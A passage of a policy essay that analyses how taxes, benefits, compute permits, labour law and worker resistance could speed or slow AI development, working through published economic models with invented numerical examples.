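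Unemployment benefits hardly affect this case for delay. They can replace a clerk's wage, but they don't make an AI system harder to misuse or help anyone find out whether it is safe. A country with excellent benefits could reasonably let insurers automate claims quickly while keeping AI out of its power stations for years.

Automation can also cause a loss of skill that cash benefits don't repair. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working for experts. When automation improves, highly skilled experts hire fewer novices, so more novices learn from less skilled experts. Output rises immediately, but the next generation knows less, and the later losses can outweigh the early gains. Paying unemployed graduates would protect their incomes but wouldn't teach them what they would have learned at work. Subsidised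 apprenticeships might do both, provided they placed novices with the best experts.

### Deployment, development and takeoff

These models are used to work out how fast automation should be adopted, and they provide little support for slowing the research behind it. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology that replaced routine workers had improved 50% more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even without any automation tax. A small tax mainly discourages automation that was barely worth doing, and it raises money that the government can redistribute. Slower technical progress raises no money and makes all automation more expensive.

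In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster progress is always beneficial if the best taxes are already in place, because the government can delay the use of new technology for as long as necessary. Costinot and Werning reach a similar conclusion. But neither model includes AI that escapes human control or lets a few people seize power. Taxing the sale of an AI system to insurers, for example, doesn't make the system any safer inside the laboratory.

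The separation between deployment and development is partly an assumption. Lehr and Restrepo assume that technology improves on a fixed schedule regardless of the tax, as do Beraja and Zorzi. If a deployment tax slowed AI research by cutting developers' revenue, the losses that Lehr and Restrepo find from slower progress would offset some of the tax's benefits to workers.

The models also mostly leave out AI that improves itself. Models that focus on AI automation may simplify what happens to workers. In *GATE* (2025), for instance, workers can either move to other tasks without difficulty or not move at all. The case for temporary delay comes mainly from cases between these extremes, where workers can move but need time.

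A government would need considerable skill to carry out any of these plans, because it would have to introduce the tax early, recognise which technologies replace workers, and remove the tax on schedule. Beraja and Zorzi concede that identifying AI software that displaces labour could be harder than identifying an automated cashier. The same accounting program might replace a junior accountant at one firm and help a junior accountant at another take on more clients.

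Colombia's opening to trade in 1990 illustrates the political difficulty. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the government should have lowered tariffs gradually, keeping a quarter of the initial protection after ten years. The sudden cut it made would have been justified only if about 20% of affected workers moved each year, and they estimate that 3% did. But the government had planned a gradual reform and sped it up partly because it feared that political opposition would stop it halfway. Governments that slow AI with a temporary tax face the opposite danger, since employers and workers who benefit from the tax may fight to keep it.

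The timescale may be an even bigger problem. The tax in the Beraja and Zorzi model takes a decade to reach its peak, while the faster software explosion illustrated earlier ends within 19 months. A tax that gave workers a few extra years to retrain would help mainly if employers adopted AI much more slowly than laboratories improved it.

If AI eventually did nearly all jobs, displaced workers would have no future wages to borrow against, so Beraja and Zorzi's efficiency argument would largely disappear. Inequality would then be a stronger reason to intervene, but a temporary benefit would no longer be adequate insurance. Delay might still help by giving a government time to establish a permanent source of income for these workers.

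## How do taxes, transfers and wages change the incentive to build AI?

Social policy changes prices even if nobody protests or votes differently. A government has to fund its benefits, and the tax it chooses may or may not fall on data centres. Labour rules affect how much it costs to employ a clerk compared with using software. Benefits also let people without work keep buying things, including from firms that use AI.

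The choice of tax probably matters most for AI development. A tax on AI hardware, or on the income from it, would discourage companies from building more, while a steady tax on consumption would barely discourage them. Higher labour costs tend to make automation more profitable. Benefits could raise or lower consumer demand.

### Why hardware could take most of the income

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare taxes and transfers using a simple description of the economy:

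Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

Y is output. K is physical capital, including buildings, ordinary machines, robots and computer chips. S is the thinking that directs those machines, which comes from human cognitive work (H) and AI software. K and S complement each other, so a large increase in one adds little to output without more of the other.

As long as AI can do only some essential tasks, human labor remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of them, software can replace human thinking and be copied onto any available hardware. Hardware then becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income going to owners of physical capital approaches 100%.

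The table illustrates this with one version of the formula, Y = 2KS/(K + S). The quantities are invented.

| Physical capital (K) | Thinking (S) | Output (Y) | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 182 | 91% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 99% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 392 | 98% |

A hundredfold increase in thinking doesn't quite double output, because there are too few machines to direct. Doubling the number of machines then nearly doubles output again.

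Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to AI software to rise at first, perhaps sharply, and then fall towards zero once software is plentiful and hardware is not. The eventual fall is surprising given how fast AI companies' revenue is growing. They assume that each input is paid roughly what it contributes, but a company with a monopoly on the best model might keep charging much more.

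The bottleneck might also limit growth less than it seems to. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, resource limits and construction delays won't prevent very rapid growth. Hardware could still earn most of the income in such an economy, but a tax that discouraged construction would affect far more of it.

### What each tax does to an investor

Growiec and colleagues focus mainly on inequality. They find that an equal payment to everyone leaves the absolute gaps between people's incomes unchanged, so a UBI's effect on those gaps depends on who pays for it. They assume investors will keep accumulating capital and don't estimate how much each tax would slow this accumulation. A hypothetical investment shows the likely direction of the taxes' effect.

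Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, almost all of it for hardware. It brings in 30 a year from AI services and spends 18 on electricity, upkeep and replacement chips, which leaves a return of 12%. Investors will build it if they earn at least 10% after tax.

A 25% tax on capital income would cut the return to 9%. A 25% compute tax would raise the cost to 125 and cut the return to 9.6%. A token tax of 10% of sales would take 3 a year and also cut the return to 9%, unless the operator could pass it on to customers. Any one of these taxes would stop this data centre from being built, but a more profitable one, with sales of 32 and the same costs, would still be built under any one of them. Moderate taxes would therefore slow the growth of AI hardware by stopping the least profitable projects.

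If the aim is to slow takeoff, another weakness of a token tax is that it might not apply when a laboratory uses its own model for research. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose charging the tax at the point of sale, and this internal use involves no sale. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, with 60 serving customers and 40 doing research. If the tax makes serving customers less profitable and the laboratory moves ten chips to research, its research capacity rises by a quarter. The laboratory would also have less revenue for its next data centre, so research might speed up at first and slow down later.

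Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has suggested a rule that would have the opposite effect. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. Combined with a token tax, a rule like this would keep laboratories from avoiding the tax by moving chips to research.

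Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, as reported by Growiec and colleagues, argue that consumption taxes could do much of the redistribution while labour's share of income is falling but before transformative AI has fully arrived. A consumption tax doesn't distort the accumulation of capital if its rate stays constant. Someone with 100 who faces a 20% tax can buy goods worth 83.3 today, or invest at 10% and buy goods worth 91.7 next year. She gets 10% more by waiting, just as she would without the tax. But if she expects the rate to rise to 30% by next year, she expects waiting to get her only 84.6, so she has little reason to invest.

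For the same reason, the tax misses the spending that matters most to takeoff. An AI company that put all its income into new data centres would consume nothing and might pay almost no tax. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a consumption tax could fail if AI systems used large amounts of resources for purposes other than human consumption, and that governments would then have to tax capital directly.

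Governments could also tax land or electricity. A tax on land value would do little to discourage data centres, because nobody can make more land or move it abroad. But it might not raise enough to replace many wages, since natural resources have historically accounted for less than 5% of income. An electricity tax would raise data centres' running costs and favour companies that use less power per calculation.

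Universal basic capital could slow AI or speed it up, depending on where the shares come from. Requiring every company to give a public fund new shares worth 2% of its value each year would work much like a tax, because an investor who would have earned 10% would earn about 7.8%. A single unexpected transfer of shares wouldn't reduce the return on later investments, but investors would probably worry that the government would do it again.

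If the fund buys shares instead, AI companies have more buyers and can raise money more cheaply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes widening what existing public capital accounts may hold, since they can currently hold index funds but not stakes in AI companies. That change could slightly accelerate development. Thomas Larsen, another member of the AI Futures Project, told the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that he doesn't want massive amounts of cash flowing into AI infrastructure, even though he considers it a good investment.

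The table combines Growiec and colleagues' results on inequality with the effects on hardware that these examples suggest. It assumes that the government divides the revenue from each tax equally among everyone.

| Instrument | Effect on inequality after transformative AI | Likely effect on AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or compute tax | Lower income inequality | Slows accumulation |
| Token tax | None in the long run | Slows it at first, but may shift chips to research |
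| Constant consumption tax | Somewhat lower income inequality | Little effect |
| Land tax | Somewhat lower income inequality | Little effect |
| Energy tax | Somewhat lower income inequality | Slows it, less so as efficiency improves |
| UBC from compulsory share transfers | Lower inequality of both income and ownership | Slows it if investors expect more transfers |
| UBC from purchased shares | Lower inequality of both income and ownership | May speed it up |

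The token tax does badly in the middle column because it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital generally. A government might reasonably choose it to fund retraining for the next five years, but not to fund a permanent UBI.

### A permit that sets both the pace and the payment

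A tax sets the price of building hardware and lets companies decide how much to build, while a permit scheme sets the amount and lets companies' bids determine the price. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not forecast, "Plan A", which includes a permit scheme and would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the United States, China and other countries agree to limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. Each government auctions tradable permits and shares the revenue among its people as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax combined with a UBI. They think the permits would be harder to evade than the tax, because companies have to buy them before building anything.

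The fourfold limit is close to the existing trend for large training runs, so it would mostly prevent an acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles each year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

In the scenario in the blog post *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States in 2032 caps robots at 80 million and AI chips at the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100s. A robot permit costs about $200,000 and the dividend is $45,000. If the government sold all 80 million robot permits at that price in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. That is close to the dividend, though the cap may include robots built earlier, and companies would also pay for compute permits.

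A cap's advantage over a tax is clearest when AI improves faster than the government expected. Suppose a $200,000 tax and a cap would both limit companies to 80 million robots, but a new model then makes robots twice as valuable. Companies would build many more robots under the tax, but under the cap they would still build 80 million, and the permit price and the dividend paid to people would rise instead.

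The cap that pays the largest dividend, however, is unlikely to be exactly the one that gives safety researchers enough time. Issuing more permits could raise total revenue if they are so scarce that the price is very high, but if permits are already plentiful, issuing more could push the price down so far that revenue falls.

A hardware cap also doesn't directly limit software, and expensive permits give companies a strong reason to get more out of each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a different trading scheme designed to encourage efficiency. If r is above 1 in the software explosion model described earlier, progress could accelerate on the permitted chips alone. Plan A therefore also bans rapid intelligence explosions and requires companies to publish their research methods. One of the plan's authors concedes in a comment on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan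 A* that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up as a market.

Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that the state would create scarcity to collect money from it. He also doubts the growth that the dividend depends on. In the scenario, the dividend pays each American $1 million a year by 2035, but he doesn't expect AI and robots to replace almost all labour that quickly. In reply, the authors defend cap-and-trade as the most market-based way to regulate the build-up, and say they have explained elsewhere why they expect explosive growth.

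Krier's doubt about growth is a bigger problem for the dividend than for the cap. If few companies wanted robots, permits would be cheap and the dividend would be small, but the cap wouldn't be holding back much construction either. If AI replaced many office workers without creating much demand for robots or new data centres, those workers would need support when permits were raising little money.

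Timing could cause a similar gap. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts a large labour shock in 2031, a year before the robot cap in its scenario. It also suggests that Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs while Republicans demanded a loose one to create wealth. A dispute about employment could then determine how much computing power AI companies get.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even without the rest of the plan, one country could auction permits for new data centres and pay out the proceeds, provided companies couldn't easily build elsewhere.

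### Higher labour costs and the case for automation

Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $45,000. Replacing her saves $5,000. If the government funds better unemployment benefits with a 10% payroll tax, and the employer bears all of it, she costs $55,000 and the saving doubles to $10,000. A consumption tax that raised the same money wouldn't make her more expensive relative to the software.

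The payroll tax also makes the software more valuable to its developer. If the software costs $20,000 a year to run, the developer's maximum annual profit from replacing this clerk rises from $30,000 to $35,000, or 17%. But if the country accounts for 5% of the developer's potential market, total potential profit rises by less than 1%. One country's labour costs are therefore more likely to affect how quickly its own firms adopt AI than how quickly laboratories improve it.

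Benefits and retraining can also affect wages by changing how many people compete for clerical work. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy where some workers compete with AI, some can help to build it and others do neither. Firms start using AI once its productivity passes a threshold proportional to:

(L_S / L_C)^a

L_S is the number of workers who compete with AI, L_C is the number who can help build it, and a is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI.

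In this model, successfully retraining clerks brings automation forward. Suppose a is one-half, and there are 80 clerks and 20 AI engineers. If 20 clerks retrain as nurses, the ratio of clerks to engineers falls from 4 to 3. Clerical wages rise, so firms adopt AI when it is 13% less productive than it would otherwise need to be. Early retirement for 20 clerks has the same effect. Retraining just five clerks as AI engineers also lowers the ratio to 3, and the extra engineers make AI cheaper to build.

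Jackson and Kanik treat the number of workers in each group as fixed, so these examples go beyond how they use their formula. But they cite earlier findings, by Lewis and by Clemens, Lewis and Postel, that automation adjusts to absorb changes in the supply of labour. Firms tend to find machines more attractive when they struggle to hire.

Retraining could instead reduce the incentive to automate if it brought people back into the labour market, because more applicants would hold down wages in the jobs they applied for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that retraining would add about 2.76 million people to the US labour force if AI progressed rapidly. They expected it to raise GDP growth by only 0.2 percentage points, so its effect on AI investment would presumably be small too.

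Job protection can both strengthen and weaken the incentive to automate. Suppose an employer can replace a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $30,000 a year, saving $20,000 annually. If it has to pay her a year's wages in severance, it needs two and a half years to recover that cost. It may wait, especially if it expects better software soon.

But the same law makes the employer less willing to hire her successor. If it expects to keep a new clerk for five years and then pay $50,000 to dismiss him, that adds $10,000 a year to the cost of employing him, and using software instead saves $30,000 a year. Strong job protection can therefore slow the replacement of existing staff while encouraging firms to automate jobs that become vacant. The fall in permanent hiring in exposed French occupations fits this pattern, but a weak economy could also make firms avoid permanent contracts.

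If 15% of clerks leave each year for ordinary reasons, more than half of the original posts will open up within five years. So job protection might slow deployment noticeably during a two-year takeoff but do much less over a decade. Payments to firms that retain and retrain their workers, which Anthropic supports, avoid some of this problem because they make current employees cheaper to keep without making new ones more expensive to dismiss.

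Jackson and Kanik suggest compensating workers who lose from AI, such as clerks, by taxing workers who gain from it, such as the engineers who build it. In their model, taxes on production distort the economy but taxes on labour don't, so the government can compensate clerks without slowing adoption. The tax rate needed to keep clerks at their old standard of living first rises and later falls as everyone else gets richer, while the rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising.

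The result depends on people working the same amount whatever the tax rate. An AI engineer facing a very high rate could retire early or move abroad, and either would slow AI development where she had been working. A moderate tax might still harm investment less than a compute tax that raised the same revenue.

### Would income support keep AI profitable?

Firms can't sell much to people with no income. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that each firm counts the wages it saves through layoffs but ignores the sales other firms lose when laid-off workers spend less.

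Suppose each of ten identical firms can save 20 by replacing its clerks. When a firm does this, its clerks spend 40 less in total, spread evenly across all ten firms, and each firm loses 0.6 in profit for every 1 it loses in sales. A firm that automates loses only 2.4 from its own layoffs, so it gains 17.6. If all ten automate, each still saves 20 but loses 24 from the combined fall in clerks' spending, which leaves it 4 worse off.

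Now suppose benefits replace half of the lost spending. Each firm loses only 12, so automation leaves it 8 better off. Firms have slightly more reason to automate than they would without the benefits, but the result is much less harmful. In this example, income support keeps automation profitable and could sustain funding for AI developers.

The effect of benefits on AI investment depends on who funds them. If the firms do, each pays 20 and recovers 12 in profit from the extra sales. This net cost of 8 leaves each firm 12 worse off, compared with 4 without the benefits. The clerks gain, but the firms have less to spend on AI. The benefits are more likely to help AI investment if the government borrows the money or taxes savings that would have sat idle.

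The main objection is that the money saved by automation goes to someone else. A firm that replaces a clerk pays part of her old wage to an AI company, which may spend it on data centres, and the firm's owners can spend or invest the rest. If competition forces firms to lower prices, customers get some of the savings too. Total demand falls only if the people who gain spend and invest less of this money than the clerk would have. So far, US spending on data-centre construction has nearly doubled in a year of weak job growth.

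Redistribution can reduce investment if the economy is at full capacity. Suppose rich owners save 60% of their income and laid-off clerks save 5%. Moving 100 from owners to clerks raises consumption by 55 and cuts saving by 55. The extra sales could persuade firms to invest more in a recession, but in a boom the drop in saving would push up interest rates and make data centres more expensive to finance.

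AI development might eventually depend much less on human customers. Growiec and colleagues describe a possible economy in which autonomous AI systems own a growing share of the capital and reinvest the proceeds in chips, robots and research. Growth accelerates while the human share of the economy shrinks. In that economy, a collapse in household spending wouldn't stop takeoff, and a UBI would affect people's welfare more than the pace of AI. Until then, supporting households during a sharp recession could help sustain AI companies' sales, though governments would probably do it for other reasons.

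### When the hardware can move

A tax may move AI development abroad without slowing it much. Suppose companies plan to build 100 data centres worldwide, 30 of them in a country that introduces a compute tax. If they move 15 of those abroad and cancel six, construction in that country falls by 70% but worldwide construction by only 6%. The country loses most of the revenue it expected from the tax, and the rest of the world gets AI almost as soon.

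Growiec and colleagues expect capital taxes without international cooperation to lead to tax havens and creative accounting by multinationals. In many countries, foreign companies also own the AI that local firms use. A country that hosts no large AI developer can't tax a developer's hardware, even if many of its clerks lose their jobs.

Taxing AI where customers use it avoids much of this problem. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax captures value in the customer's country wherever the model runs, so an AI company can't avoid it by moving its data centre. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar idea for universal basic capital, in which a company's contribution depends on its domestic sales. These designs protect the revenue that pays for benefits but do less to slow development, since a laboratory can train its next model anywhere and recover the cost from customers in other countries.

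Hardware is harder to move abroad than money, because a data centre needs a large power supply, permission to build and access to advanced chips, and it may face local opposition there too. A country that controls part of the chip supply chain could also restrict exports, as the Sanders bill proposes, to keep its tax from pushing construction elsewhere.

Plan A deals with relocation by covering every country with a major AI programme or an important role in making chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Some computing power could still escape the cap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that someone could train a frontier model by linking 5% to 10% of the phones and computers in use today. Hiding this would be very hard now but could become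 easier if consumer hardware grew rapidly.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, an American compute tax could slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The tax would lose that effect if it drove the leading American laboratories to train models abroad, where they could keep making the advances that others copy.

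## Has anyone modelled the whole feedback loop?

No published model seems to cover the whole loop between social policy and AI. A complete model would need three links. First, AI progress causes some workers to lose jobs or wages. Second, institutions such as benefits, retraining and labour law make those workers more or less likely to resist. Third, their resistance, or a government's attempt to prevent it, changes how fast AI improves, which affects how many workers lose out next.

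*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a version of this argument. It predicts that without redistribution, protected roles or similar measures, "anti-AI radicals" may organise against AI entrepreneurs and the people who depend on AI. But it has no equations, so a reader can't work out how much redistribution would prevent this or how far such groups would slow AI. Most existing mathematical models cover either AI investment without politics or politics without AI research.

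### Models of investment

*GATE*, a simulation by Epoch AI, models in detail how the economy affects AI. Spending on chips and research raises "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, output rises, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. This completes a feedback loop through investment, but the model doesn't include one through politics.

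A single planner makes every decision in *GATE*, aiming to maximise the consumption of one representative household. If AI replaces a clerk, that household loses her labour but gains the extra output, so nobody has a reason to protest. *GATE* doesn't calculate wages. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, but they have to set these policies themselves. If a million people lost their jobs in 2028, the model wouldn't add a hardware tax in 2029 in response.

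Seth Benzell and Victor Yifan Ye's 2024 white paper, a global simulation of transformative AI, focuses more on governments. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social scientists, cites it as part of work on how tax, trade and regulatory policy interact with new technology. Growiec and colleagues cite its warning that a UBI would probably need international coordination to keep capital from moving abroad. But that reaction would come from owners avoiding a tax, not from workers resisting AI.

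*The AI Layoff Trap* models a feedback loop through consumer demand. In its model, a UBI raises living standards but leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. A clerk receives the same UBI whether or not she has a job, so her employer saves just as much by dismissing her. The model leaves out politics, and its firms decide only whether to use AI, not how quickly to improve it.

### Revolt, redistribution and repression

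Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, come closest to the full loop. In their model, the state represents the owners of capital, and workers can revolt and seize that capital. A revolt succeeds only if enough workers join, and each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is. If the direct cost of revolting is negligible, the chance that the regime survives is:

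survival = labour income ÷ (β × capital income)

A higher β means a successful revolt is more rewarding. Automation beyond a certain point raises capital income and lowers labour income, and both changes make a successful revolt more likely. Individual firms ignore this risk because one firm's automation hardly changes it.

The state can restrict automation, provide public services that workers would lose by revolting, or pay for repression. The table applies the model's formulas to invented inputs. The economy has 5 units of capital and 10 of labour, β is 8, and workers value each dollar of public services at three dollars. Repression costs a tenth of output and cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 5%.

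| State's policy | Tasks automated | Output | Chance the regime survives | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 15.0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Restriction only | 14% | 13.5 | 80% | 1.46 |
| Restriction and redistribution | 24% | 14.7 | 77% | 1.84 |
| Repression | 72% | 11.0 | 95% | 6.47 |

Redistribution lets the state allow more automation than it could with restriction alone, which fits the idea that compensation speeds up the use of AI. But the state still holds automation below the level firms would choose. Under repression, owners automate so much that output falls, because they replace people who would have done the work more cheaply. The order of the four automation levels holds generally in the model, but the percentages depend on the inputs.

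Repression is clearly the better choice for owners in this example because the threat of revolt is severe. Redistribution can be better for them if the threat is weak, capital is scarce or repression is expensive. As capital accumulates and automation spreads, redistribution costs owners more, while repression still costs the same share of output. A state might therefore begin by redistributing and later switch to repression, so generous benefits in the early years of AI wouldn't necessarily last.

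Governments have tried all of these policies. Acemoglu and colleagues repeat a story that the Roman emperor Vespasian refused a cheaper way to move heavy columns because he wanted to keep poor people in work. Mexico's government repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

A revolt that seizes all capital is very different from a county vote on a data centre. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a model by Roy and Saha in which workers with different skills vote on automation and redistribution. Depending on their skills and the technology, voters choose either maximum automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it. In this model, fast adoption therefore comes with compensation, as the compensation hypothesis would suggest.

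*Automation and Repression* leaves out AI research. In its model, the productivity of each unit of capital stays constant, and the economy grows by accumulating more capital. The threat of revolt can change how many tasks firms automate, but the model includes no improvement in technology that the threat could slow.

Unrest might even speed up some AI research. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes a study which found that, in China, the use of facial recognition against local unrest and the development of AI reinforced each other. Facial recognition is much narrower than the systems that could start a takeoff, but the study is a good reason not to assume that resistance always slows AI.

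### Two preprints on instability

Two preprints from 2026, each by an independent researcher working alone, connect redistribution with instability. Neither is strong enough to fill the gap.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability into a single measure of welfare. The formula implies a minimum amount of redistribution, below which no level of automation improves welfare. Kandasamy tests the formula with simulated agents, and one set finds a best level of automation close to the one calculated from the formula. But these agents follow rules derived from the formula, so the match mostly shows that the arithmetic is correct.

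A second set of agents, which learned by trial and reward, instead combined high automation with little redistribution. This scored well but defeated the purpose of the measure. Kandasamy concludes that a government would need to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately.

A more basic problem with the preprint's supporting evidence is that its index of prosperity adjusts for inflation twice. If real income per person rose 20%, inequality stayed the same and prices rose 50%, the index would fall by 20%. Kandasamy defends the double adjustment as a deliberate choice, but it can make ordinary inflation look like harm from automation.

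Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolution. Countries have room to choose how much they redistribute. In 2019, the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients (where 0 is perfect equality) of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

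Ova also estimates how long people remain willing to revolt after their living standards fall:

length = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(Δ ÷ ε)

Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest fall that could make people revolt, and γ is how quickly they get used to being poorer. If a fall is seven times the minimum, people remain willing to revolt for about four years if they get used to half of it in 1.4 years, and for almost nine if that takes 3.1 years. Ova gives roughly this range, and a short takeoff could fit within it.

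Ova is the more careful of the two authors and describes the paper as a synthesis, not a unified model. Ova also concedes that fifteen failed predictions of capitalism's collapse are consistent with a risk of up to 18% each time. But the paper is about revolution and doesn't model AI progress.

### The missing link

The table shows what each model contains.

| Model | Workers lose income | Policy can compensate them | They resist | AI research advances | Resistance changes AI research |
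|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the user adds a limit |
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, only adoption |
| Kandasamy | Yes | Yes | Only as a stability threshold | No | No |
| Ova | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The models from earlier sections don't fill the last column either. The comparison of England and China links poor relief to technology through people's willingness to take risks, and the models of the best pace of automation mostly assume that technology improves on a fixed schedule.

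In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues listed feedback loops in which the economy affects "the pace and direction of AI development" as a subject for future research.

### A minimal model

A single equation can connect all three links. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

g(next year) = 3 − t × b − k × (1 − b) × g(this year)

Here g is the number of times AI capability doubles in a year. Without resistance or financing costs, it would double three times, an eightfold improvement. Policy compensates a share b of workers' losses. The strength of resistance is k. If k is 0.9 and nobody is compensated, each doubling this year means 0.9 fewer doublings next year. The financing drag, t, is the number of doublings lost each year if the government compensates everyone in full.

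If progress settles at a steady rate, g is the same in both years and the equation becomes:

g = (3 − t × b) ÷ (1 + k × (1 − b))

With k at 0.9 and no financing drag, the steady rate is 1.58 doublings a year without compensation and 2.54 if policy compensates 80% of losses. In this case, compensation speeds up AI by reducing resistance.

Financing can reverse the result. Without compensation, resistance slows AI by 0.9 × 1.58, or about 1.42, doublings a year. Full compensation would remove that slowdown, but financing it would slow AI by t doublings a year, so it speeds up AI only if t is below about 1.42. The same threshold applies to any level of compensation, so if t is higher, compensating 80% of losses makes AI slower than no compensation would.

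### Surges and stops

The equation also shows how progress could swing from year to year. The table starts with three doublings in the first year and keeps k at 0.9.

| Year | No compensation | Half compensated, t = 0 | Half compensated, t = 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 2.26 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Without compensation, rapid progress provokes so much resistance that AI progress almost stops the next year. Few people then lose work, resistance fades, and progress surges again. Each swing is 90% as large as the last, so the swings take more than six years to shrink by half. Compensating half of the losses makes each swing only 45% as large as the last, so progress soon steadies.

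Surges could be dangerous even if average progress is slow. Suppose safety testers can keep up with two doublings a year. Without compensation, they fall one doubling behind in the first year, catch up in the second, and fall behind again in the third. The long-run rate in the last column is the same 1.58 doublings a year, but the testers never fall behind again after the first year.

Smoother progress can still be too fast for safety testing. When compensation has no financing drag, progress settles at about 2.07 doublings a year, slightly more than the testers can handle, so they never fully catch up. A country that compensated workers to avoid sudden stops might need other rules to keep AI from advancing too quickly.

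Stops can help if testers and regulators use the time well. They could also do harm if safety teams lose funding or experienced staff, or if companies rush to release models before the next restriction. Chips and research ideas might accumulate during a stop and make the next surge larger, an effect the equation leaves out.

### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have measured b, k or t for AI. Estimating b would be easiest, because governments know how much they pay in benefits. The 40% replacement rate in Beraja and Zorzi's model is probably too high for b, since it leaves out workers who don't qualify and losses that continue after payments run out.

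Data centre cancellations allow a very rough guess at k. Those in the first nine months of 2026 were worth about 9% of planned American investment. If computing power would otherwise have quadrupled in a year, losing 9% of the additions would reduce its growth to 3.73-fold, which is about 0.1 fewer doublings. Dividing that by three doublings of progress gives a k of about 0.03.

Even a k of 0.03 may overstate the effect of anger about jobs, which probably explains little of the opposition to data centres. But that estimate leaves out laws that legislators have not yet passed. A worldwide freeze on new chips would remove about two doublings a year and put k near 0.67. For k to reach the illustration's value of 0.9, resistance would have to slow software research as well as construction.

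How support is financed matters much more if resistance is weak. With k at 0.03, full compensation slows AI once t exceeds about 0.1. A tax that cut the growth in developers' computing power by 7% each year would be enough to cause this. A steady consumption tax would have a t close to zero, so support financed that way might speed AI up slightly. If resistance stays near its current level, the choice of tax probably affects the pace of AI more than any reduction in resistance from the benefits.

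### What a straight line leaves out

The equation stops making sense when resistance is very strong. If k is 1.2 and nobody receives compensation, three doublings in one year lead to minus 0.6 doublings the next, which would mean AI had become less capable. If progress can't fall below zero, it alternates between three doublings and none, and never settles. Compensating more than a sixth of losses would let it settle eventually.

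Real politics is unlikely to respond in proportion to each doubling. Voters might tolerate several years of job losses and then elect a government that bans new data centres. The ban could stay in force after the anger had faded, whereas resistance in the equation disappears as soon as progress slows. People also react before they lose anything, and *Meeting the Coming Wave* argues that political conflict over AI and work is about more than how to compensate people after disruption.

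The one-year delay is also arbitrary. If employers take five years to adopt each new model, many job losses will come long after the research that caused them. The equation fixes the underlying rate at three doublings a year, so it can't represent a software intelligence explosion.

Governments might also reduce resistance by force, which would lower k without compensating anyone. If they used AI for surveillance, as in the Chinese study, k could even become negative.

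Researchers could build a better model by extending *GATE*, which lets users tax hardware and cap training runs. They could replace those fixed settings with a rule that tightens restrictions as uncompensated losses grow. They would also have to divide the model's single household into workers and owners, and let displaced workers find new jobs gradually. *GATE* calls for more realistic job changes in its limitations section, and suggests adding regulations that keep AI out of occupations such as law.

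## Do people who share the gains accept more or less risk?

Benefits and dividends also change what people stand to lose or gain from a dangerous technology. A secure income gives people more to lose, so it should make them accept less risk. If a dividend is paid only when AI succeeds, people have more to gain and should become more willing to take risks. But they also have more reason to want AI made safe, so the dividend could make them both less patient with delays and more supportive of safety research.

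Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clerk's life is worth 4 to her now and would be worth 6 if AI succeeded. A catastrophe would kill her, which counts as 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead with AI is worth (1 − p) × 6 to her on average. This is more than 4 if p is below 1 − 4/6, or one third.

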